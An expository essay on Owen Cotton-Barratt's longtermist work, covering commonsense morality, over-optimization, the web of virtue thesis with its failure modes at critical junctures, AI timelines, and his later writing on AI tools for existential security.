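As longtermism becomes better known, some people will judge it by the motives of those who promote it. Cotton-Barratt's third argument is that following ordinary moral rules is a costly signal of good intent. Many of these rules hinder corruption, so following them requires little sacrifice from people who aren't self-interested but a lot from people who are. He thinks that if commonsense morality were otherwise a bad idea, the signal would be quite unlikely to make it worthwhile. But he thinks it is a good idea anyway, so the signal is a reason to give it somewhat more emphasis.

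A commenter added that a movement's early reputation may determine how large it eventually grows. Scientists or politicians deciding whether to cooperate with longtermists would also want evidence that longtermists won't take advantage of them.

Suppose a good reputation is worth 10 units, and a sincere person loses 2 by keeping to the rules while a swindler loses 30 in takings. Only the sincere person will keep to them. But a swindler who expects to steal 1,000 once everybody trusts them will give up 30 first, so rule-following is least reliable as a sign of sincerity when the stakes are highest. A sincere altruist also gives up a lot by staying honest if they think a particular lie would do enormous good. When they stay honest anyway, other people learn something about their restraint as well as their motives, and probably care about both.

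### Searching too hard for the best option

Cotton-Barratt later applied the worry about confident calculation to ordinary tasks in *Don't Over-Optimize Things* (2022). The paper divides the work of making something as good as possible into two stages. People first reflect on its purpose, and then look for the option that best serves that purpose. Over-optimizing means putting too much into the search for the best option, given how well they understand the purpose.

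In Cotton-Barratt's deliberately exaggerated example, an executive is late for a meeting in a nearby city and asks her assistant to get her there as fast as possible. A taxi would take 90 minutes and the train 100, including the wait and transfers. The assistant finds a helicopter that would take 65 minutes, then a driver who would take 60 by speeding. Speeding to the helipad would cut the helicopter trip to 57 minutes, and taking off from the nearest patch of land, with or without the owner's permission, should cut it to under 55. Finally, the assistant considers having a private jet take off from the street and the executive parachute from it onto the hotel roof with an instructor.

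The plans get worse as they get faster, because speed was only part of what she wanted. Cotton-Barratt sees this as a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop being a good guide once people make it their target. The assistant has also ignored useful knowledge. Taxis and trains came to mind first because they are common, and they are common because they are often good choices. This resembles the argument about selected rules, but it is easier to accept because taxi passengers find out the same day whether they chose well.

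Ordinary morality would have ruled out the speeding and the trespassing, but not a legal helicopter flight that costs thousands of dollars more than the executive would want to spend. To avoid that mistake, the assistant has to ask her what matters besides speed.

Cotton-Barratt thinks it is often worth spending 3–30% of the time for an activity on reflecting about its purpose. He gives a toy calculation in which each doubling of reflection time makes the work 10% better, and the best share comes out at about 12%. One can reproduce this by letting *f* be the share of time spent on reflection. The value of the work is then proportional to

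(1 − *f*) × *f*^0.1375,

where 0.1375 is the base-2 logarithm of 1.1. The expression peaks at *f* = 0.1375/1.1375, or 12%. The peak is fairly flat, and someone who spends 3% or 30% instead loses only about a tenth of the value, so in this model there is no need to get the share exactly right.

Even thoughtful people understand a purpose imperfectly, so Cotton-Barratt also suggests searching less hard for the best option. People can take the first pretty good option, or draw up a shortlist and pick whichever feels best.

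Hard optimization is still right in some cases. In the final of a chess competition with a large prize, the purpose is clear and more reflection won't add much. Searching hard is also useful when people don't know how much their options differ, because some may be hundreds of times better than others. And it is a good way to generate ideas, provided that nobody feels bound to accept the winner. (One reader suggested that the assistant's frantic search might eventually lead to a sensible plan, in which the driver goes at a safe speed and the executive joins the start of the meeting by video.)

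Another reader, David Johnston, was wary of cases where some options look hundreds of times better than others. If a plan's value seems to vary by orders of magnitude with the factors someone has considered, it may vary just as much with factors they have left out. This warning matters more for longtermists, who often compare options that seem to differ by this much, than for someone choosing a train.

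A third reader said that highly optimized systems can become rigid and fragile, with no slack to absorb shocks. Cotton-Barratt asked whether this was the trade-off between performance and robustness in control theory. Queues are a simple example. In the standard single-server model, a customer's average time in the system is the average service time divided by the share of time the server is idle. This average is five times the service time when the server is busy 80% of the time, and twenty times when it is busy 95% of the time.

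### Steering other people

In a companion post, Cotton-Barratt argues that optimizing is especially risky in social life, using the slogan "optimizers make bad friends". He warns against trying to get a particular response from someone who hasn't agreed to help, for example by planning a conversation so that they say yes. He has no objection to looking for the clearest explanation or for ways to make a person feel comfortable.

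People are often good at noticing that someone is steering them, and Cotton-Barratt thinks they are often right to penalize it. One reason is that people who want a particular outcome share information selectively. Suppose two students each take twelve subjects. You happen to learn that one got a B+ in chemistry, and you hear the other bragging about an A− in history. The first may well be the stronger student overall, because the second probably chose their best grade to brag about.

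The other reason is deterrence. If people only discount what a manipulator tells them, manipulation will often still benefit the manipulator, so Cotton-Barratt thinks there should be an extra penalty, large enough to make up for unnoticed attempts. For example, if people notice one attempt in four, and each unnoticed attempt gains the manipulator 1 unit, the penalty for the noticed attempt has to be at least 3 units to cancel the gains from the other three.

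He thinks this matters for anyone building a community. Elmo's dinners are at risk too if his guests suspect that he asks about their views in order to recruit them. A commenter objected that officials in Washington find lobbyists' research useful even though it is slanted. But officials know what lobbyists are paid to do, whereas dinner guests expect their host to be interested in them.

### Trying out new norms

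Members of a discussion group who had read the essay on everyday longtermism suggested a way to find rules worth adding to commonsense morality. Their model was washing one's hands after using the toilet. It is a specific action with a specific cue, it helps society avoid disease at scale, and most people know roughly why they do it. (It is also an easy case, because it prevents illness within days.) The group proposed describing other possible norms in short imagined scenes and discussing what would happen if everyone adopted them.

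In one scene, Casey wants to hire an applicant who doesn't meet the formal requirements. Casey trusts their own instincts, but imagines hundreds of people facing a similar decision and wouldn't trust a hundred of them to choose well. Exceptions might also disadvantage people from underrepresented groups in ways that are hard to see. Casey therefore follows the procedure.

Suppose a good exception gains 10 units and a bad one loses 10. If Casey is right 80% of the time, an exception is worth 6 units on average. If a typical manager is right 40% of the time, it is worth −2. Casey gives up those 6 units by following the procedure, and doesn't stop anyone else from making exceptions. Following it still makes sense if others will copy Casey, or if Casey's confidence is misplaced. The second possibility is serious because managers with poor instincts often trust them just as much.

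Cotton-Barratt liked the approach but thought it was "at least unclear" whether some of the scenes contained good ideas, though he didn't say which. One may be the scene in which Dylan turns down a job on automated camera monitoring for the police. Dylan thinks the work would most likely do good but could plausibly enable abuse. The refusal helps only if the police then drop the project or hire somebody more careful.

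Cotton-Barratt also wanted more discussion of how much good each norm would do if everyone followed it, since people have limited attention for promoting norms. In another scene, Eve spends a minute summarizing an article before she shares it, which is considerate but probably not a habit that a movement should campaign for. Frankie emails colleagues about masks and hand gel at the first news of a possible pandemic, and that behavior is more worth promoting.

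### What a longtermist society would owe the living

Widespread adoption of longtermism could also affect what governments do for people alive now. Cotton-Barratt and Rose Hadshar's chapter "What Would a Longtermist Society Look Like?" appeared in *Essays on Longtermism* (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad 2025). According to one response to the chapter, the societies it describes range from a partially longtermist one, which devotes 2–10% of its resources to longtermist goals, to a strict one, which might devote 10–85%.

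The chapter's main reassurance, quoted in another response, is that even the strictest longtermist state would spend a good deal on its present citizens. People whose basic needs are unmet can't do complex work, and unhappy people are less productive. Cotton-Barratt and Hadshar compare such a state to a company that gives its staff good offices and food to raise profits. A state whose citizens are not all longtermists also has to keep them content to stay in power.

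The reassurance does not cover everyone, since dying people, for example, will not repay the cost of their care through future work. The same response quotes Cotton-Barratt and Hadshar as finding it "conceivable" that a longtermist state would not fund palliative care or support long retirements.

The critic who quotes these passages objects instead that nobody can check for decades whether a longtermist state is achieving its goals, so its officials have to use measurable proxies, and the future people they claim to represent can't complain. The critic expects such a state to promote believers, sideline sceptics and gradually lose the ability to notice its mistakes. The critic's example is Soviet planning, in which factories met tonnage targets by making heavy, useless goods. The critic prefers projects that produce evidence within years, commitments that later people can reverse, and funding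 for critics.

Cotton-Barratt replied that he basically agreed with the main point of this criticism, but that the critic was objecting to a claim the chapter didn't make. He conceded that the chapter may have been compatible with the view the critic disliked, and wished he and Hadshar had written more about the danger. The Soviet case suggests that better decision-making is a poor proxy goal for a state that punishes people for reporting bad decisions.

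Hadshar made a larger concession, writing that she had become more worried about AI making humans instrumentally obsolete and was no longer confident that a strict longtermist state would have practical reasons to look after its citizens. If machines do the work, such a state has about as little practical reason to care for a healthy young engineer as for a dying patient. She added that she and Cotton-Barratt had not meant to endorse the strict view, and that they made the argument partly because they care about present people for their own sake.

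Commonsense morality protects the patient and the engineer better than an argument based on productivity does, since few people think the duty to care for the sick depends on what the sick can produce. But the three arguments for keeping to commonsense morality also rest on its usefulness for the future, so a strict longtermist who accepted only those arguments would still have to ask whether care for the dying is one of the rules to abandon.

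## Character, decisive moments and the timing of advanced AI

People who follow the everyday blueprint still have to decide whose decisions to improve. Cotton-Barratt takes up that question in another essay, where he looks for a strategy more specific than "maximise expected value" but more general than "work on AI safety". He wanted it to suit anyone in a society roughly like ours, whatever the century, and later described this as wanting a blueprint that would look good under the timeless lens. He calls his answer the *web of virtue thesis*, and warns that he hasn't "nailed what's going on".

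### Five assumptions

1. **Longtermism.** Most of what matters about people's actions, in expectation, is their effect on the long-term future. (This is stronger than the "significant part" in Cotton-Barratt's usual definition, but he thinks the conclusions may interest people who only partly believe it.)
2. **Cluefulness.** Nobody can predict the effects of actions precisely, but people can make reasonable guesses about the broad direction of some of them.
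3. **Hinge.** Critical junctures do sometimes occur, and people's actions affect the future mostly by changing how those junctures turn out.
4. **Key virtue.** Given how little people know, the best available predictor of whether a critical juncture will go well is how far the people and institutions involved have certain good properties, the *key virtues*.
5. **No hypocrisy.** Anyone who wants others to adopt a virtue should show it themselves.

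If most impact passes through critical junctures, it is good to make them go well. People usually can't prepare for a particular juncture, because they don't know where or when it will come, but they can make it more likely that whoever is there will be wise and honest. An engineer building an important new technology, or a diplomat on the UN Security Council, can start with their own character. Most people will never be that close, but they can encourage these virtues in the engineer, in the teacher who will one day teach the engineer, or in the school head who hires the teacher. Because people distrust hypocrites, everyone who encourages these virtues needs to have them too.

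Cotton-Barratt concludes that most people, and suitable institutions, should cultivate the key virtues in themselves and others, with somewhat more attention to those likely to be near a critical juncture. They should also cultivate *web virtues*, which help the key virtues to spread. His tentative examples include being open about one's values, disagreeing respectfully but firmly, and being willing to hold power without desperately seeking it. He wants people to be critical of any such list, because a mistaken virtue could spread in the same way.

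The hinge assumption gives him a partial answer to Thorstad's doubts about lasting effects. A good habit only has to last until someone makes a decision whose results last a thousand years. If one of Diya's readers becomes a regulator, Diya's influence could matter even if it fades completely after a single important meeting.

But the hinge assumption is also easy to doubt. The claim that critical junctures exist is modest, since a new technology that might cause extinction would produce one, but it is much less obvious that most impact depends on them. Cotton-Barratt invites sceptics to broaden what counts as critical until this seems true. That saves the thesis but makes its advice vaguer, because if thousands of committee meetings are critical, nearly everybody is near a critical juncture. The cluefulness assumption just rejects cluelessness, and DiGiovanni would still ask why anyone should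 expect honest decision-makers to leave the whole future better off.

### How a critical juncture goes wrong

Cotton-Barratt identifies the key virtues by asking which ones could cause serious problems if they were missing. If a critical juncture ends badly, the people involved didn't know what would happen, didn't care enough, or weren't competent enough to prevent it. He subdivides ignorance and indifference, which gives five kinds of failure. The middle column below adds an invented example in which a company is about to release a powerful AI system with a dangerous flaw.

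| Failure | At the AI company | What helps to prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody knew | No one anywhere has thought of this kind of flaw. | Farsightedness, meaning accurate beliefs and the habit of thinking consequences through. Research by outsiders. |
| Someone knew, but not all the key people | A junior tester found the flaw, and the executives never heard. | Skill and effort in spreading knowledge. Curiosity, humility and a wish to reconcile different views. Whistleblower protection and independent review. |
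| They cared too little about the outcome | The executives know that the harm will fall mostly on later generations, and aren't bothered. | Longtermism, altruism and scope sensitivity (caring more about larger effects). |
| They cared more about other things | They are afraid that a rival will release first. | Integrity, cooperativeness, legibility and rules against conflicts of interest. |
| They weren't competent enough | They try to fix the flaw and fail. | Skill, and capable people in charge. Technical solutions from outsiders. |

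Cotton-Barratt worries particularly about power struggles, and about people's fear of them. A company that expects its rival to cut corners has a reason to cut them first, even if both would rather be careful. *Legibility*, or being easy for outsiders to understand, can help because a rival that sees the company is careful has less to fear.

A good outcome requires avoiding all five failures. If the company has an independent 90% chance of avoiding each one, it has a 59% chance of avoiding them all. If the tester's warning has only a 50% chance of reaching the executives, that drops to 33%. So the virtue most worth promoting is often the one a particular institution lacks, and a general campaign for good character could easily miss it.

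### Lighthouses

People far from a decision can also help directly, by producing knowledge that the decision-makers will need. A researcher who has never met the executives might work out years in advance what kinds of flaw to look for, or how to fix them. Cotton-Barratt calls this building *lighthouses*. Distant researchers know less about the details, but they are often easier to interest in the problem than busy decision-makers, and they can do much of the analysis before anyone is in a hurry.

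A good lighthouse addresses an important juncture, is easy to find, looks worth consulting, and offers useful insight. Even a brilliant report has no effect if no decision-maker has heard of it. If a report is famous but mistaken, it may do more harm than good, because everyone who relies on it will err in the same direction. Cotton-Barratt thinks lighthouse builders especially need to communicate clearly and stay focused on what matters most. Integrity and cooperativeness matter more for the people making the decision, though he expects that lighthouse builders will often help spread virtues too.

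Lighthouses have an advantage over character when a problem is mainly technical. Once a researcher has published a reliable test for a flaw, thousands of engineers can use it the same week, but they can't acquire integrity that quickly.

### Is character the best predictor?

Cotton-Barratt adopts the key virtue assumption because he has given the question some attention for years and hasn't thought of a better predictor. He would probably act on it until somebody proposes a better one. This is a sensible way to choose a working assumption, but the best predictor so far may still be poor.

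The assumption is also hard to test, because he uses "virtue" in an old-fashioned sense that covers any good property, including those of institutions. If a study found that independent review prevented disasters and honest staff did not, he could count independent review as the virtue.

The most obvious rival predictors are features of the situation, such as how hard the technical problem is, how much time people have and how many competitors they face. A good predictor also isn't necessarily the best thing to work on. Suppose that honest executives would raise the chance of a good outcome by 20 percentage points, but bringing them to power would take 20 years. An agreement among companies to wait six months might add only 5 points but take two years to negotiate. Work on the agreement would then add 2.5 points per year, compared with 1 point per year for work on bringing honest executives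 to power.

A commenter on the essay, who was not a practitioner, thought policy specialists already had a better model called COM-B, in which people's *behaviour* depends on their *capability*, *opportunity* and *motivation*. The commenter understood it to be fairly standard in governance reform in international development, and matched capability with competence, opportunity with knowing about the problem, and motivation with caring enough to solve it. Academic papers support COM-B, and it includes tools for planning how to influence people. The commenter also complained more broadly that papers from the Future of Humanity Institute and its Oxford neighbour, the Global Priorities Institute, seemed to derive basic policy knowledge from scratch, "often worse than the original".

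The match is looser than the commenter thought, which makes the comparison more useful. Course slides titled *COM-B*, which credit the model to Michie and colleagues (2011), place knowledge under capability. Opportunity means the outside factors that make a behaviour possible, such as time, resources and cultural norms. Cotton-Barratt's list has no clear place for these. A tester can know about the flaw, care about it and be able to fix it, but have only four days for a job that takes four months. Better institutions would solve part of the problem by giving the tester more time, but a company under pressure from its rivals may feel unable to do that.

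Critics dispute how much evidence supports COM-B, so it is hard to say that it predicts behaviour better than the key virtues do. But it does draw attention to deadlines and competition, which good character alone won't remove.

### When will the decisive moments come?

Patient longtermists expect most of the decisive moments for the future to be far off, while urgent longtermists expect most of them soon. In the essay on everyday longtermism, Cotton-Barratt guesses that its guidance has very limited influence on anything in the next decade or two. He thinks it is very important for critical junctures more than 50 or 100 years away, and of intermediate importance for those in between.

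In January 2021, Cotton-Barratt explained his fifty-year planning horizon by imagining critical AI junctures 40 years away, around 2061. This was an illustration, not a forecast. But even 40 years is shorter than the timescale on which he thinks everyday longtermism matters most.

AI has advanced quickly since then, so earlier dates are worth considering too. The table lists three invented dates alongside Cotton-Barratt's and applies his guess about leverage to each, counting from late 2026. It also gives the age at each date of one of Bob's primary school pupils, who is now seven.

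| When AI brings critical junctures | Years away | Pupil's age | Leverage of everyday longtermism |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 4 | 11 | Very limited |
| 2040 | 14 | 21 | Very limited |
| 2050 | 24 | 31 | In between |
| 2061 (Cotton-Barratt's illustration) | 35 | 42 | In between |

Even the latest date is 15 years short of the fifty-year mark. But AI may bring several critical junctures, spread over decades. Companies are already deciding how to train and test their systems, and people may still be arguing about how to govern a world with advanced AI when Bob's pupils are middle-aged.

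Cotton-Barratt's guess that everyday longtermism matters more for distant junctures also depends on whether virtues spread faster than they fade. An influence that grows by 5% a year doubles in 14 years and is more than eleven times as large after 50. One that shrinks by 5% a year falls to about half after 14 years and 8% after 50, so it would matter most for junctures that come soon. His idea that good decision-making is a deep basin of attraction supports the case for growth.

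### What this implies for AI risk

The web of virtue thesis is meant for people who don't know where or when the next critical juncture will come. People who expect AI to bring critical junctures within a decade or two have a fair idea of when, and also of where, because a small number of companies and governments will make many of the important decisions about AI. They would be ignoring useful information if they followed only advice that would also have suited people in 1870.

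If the junctures are that close, Cotton-Barratt's essays support direct work on AI risk. He says that the sooner the crucial moments come, the less an everyday perspective is worth compared with "just trying to address the crucial problems directly". Some direct work, such as developing better tests for dangerous behaviour, also builds lighthouses.

If advanced AI is 40 years away, a student influenced today can become a professor and shape the conduct of engineers who will be close to the decisions about it. If it is five years away, influence can reach only people who already work at AI companies, in government or as advisers. In that time, institutions are probably easier to improve than personal character. A company can adopt whistleblower protection or independent review within a year, but nobody knows how to make its chief executive wise that quickly.

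Slow cultural change comes last, but it is still worth something to people who are unsure about the dates. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that the decisive moments come within 20 years, a 30% chance that they come in 20 to 50 years, and a 20% chance that they come later. Suppose also that cultural work is worth 0.05, 0.5 and 1 in these three cases, and direct work is worth 1, 0.5 and 0.1. With these invented numbers, direct work has an expected value of 0.67 and cultural work 0.375. Someone who is twice as good at cultural work as at direct work should still choose cultural work. More than half of its value comes from the 20% chance of a late date, so they should plan it for that case and not rush.

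### Cotton-Barratt's later work on AI tools

Between March 2025 and April 2026, Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, published nine articles that Cotton-Barratt co-wrote. Most are about using AI to help people reason and coordinate.

In Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), Cotton-Barratt and Lizka Vaintrob argue that rapid AI progress is the greatest driver of existential risk but could also help people reduce it. They want to speed up the development of three kinds of tools: those that help people understand what is coming, those that help groups cooperate, and those that target a particular risk, for instance by automating AI safety research. Developers could do this by collecting specialised training data, building better tests of performance, or persuading companies to give the work more computing power.

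Markets will eventually produce many of these tools anyway, so working on them now may bring them only a few months sooner. Cotton-Barratt and Vaintrob think a few months could matter a great deal if a defence then arrives before the danger it addresses. If the defence is equally likely to arrive at any time from 24 months before the danger to 24 months after, speeding it up by three months has about a 6% chance (3/48) of changing which comes first. This is a substantial benefit if the danger is a catastrophe. They suggest, as a judgement rather than a calculation, that perhaps 30% of people working on existential risk should focus on such tools now.

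Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) describes tools for *strategic awareness*, meaning an understanding of one's situation and options. One would answer questions about the future with probabilities and be as easy to use as a search engine. Another would simulate a scenario hundreds of times and report its "hinge points", including places where a small change could alter the outcome. A third would analyse public information to suggest why a company or government had acted as it did. Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors write that people are approaching advanced AI with very little understanding of "which might be the key branch points".

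The web of virtue thesis arose from a similar problem, that people can't tell where the critical junctures are. The main texts of the two articles don't mention the 2020–21 essays, so the idea that the tools continue the earlier project is an inference. The change of approach is easy to explain, since Cotton-Barratt and Vaintrob say that deliberately speeding up particular AI applications would have seemed a stretch five years earlier, when Cotton-Barratt was writing about blueprints.

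The tools could prevent several of the failures in his earlier analysis. Forecasts help when nobody knows about a danger, and tools that trace where claims come from could help a warning reach the right people. Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) also includes systems that check whether rivals are keeping an agreement without revealing the rivals' secrets. Such a system could supply the opportunity that COM-B requires, since an executive who can verify that a competitor has paused can pause too without falling behind that competitor.

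Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors want people to realise "how clueless we are" about AI and to treat this as a risk. They mean ignorance that better tools might reduce, which is narrower than the cluelessness about the whole future that philosophers discuss. But nobody can check a simulation of 2030 until 2030, and past cases offer little guidance on many of the most important questions. A tool with a good record of predicting elections a year ahead could still be unreliable about the next century.

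The tools help less when people know what will happen and don't care. Some of the proposals would help with moral reflection, but only if users want that help. The tools could also be dangerous if they make people more strategic without making them more virtuous. Forecasts would help people whose schemes harm everyone else, and if more computing power gives better foresight, rich organisations could use it to outmanoeuvre others. Negotiation tools could help companies collude or a small group plan a coup.

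In Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics*, Cotton-Barratt and Lukas Finnveden argue that as AI takes over more research and development, whoever devotes enough computing power to tools for finding out what is true will be able to build strong ones quickly. A few people at AI companies and in governments will control much of that computing power, so their character could determine whether anyone builds the tools in time and who gets to use them.
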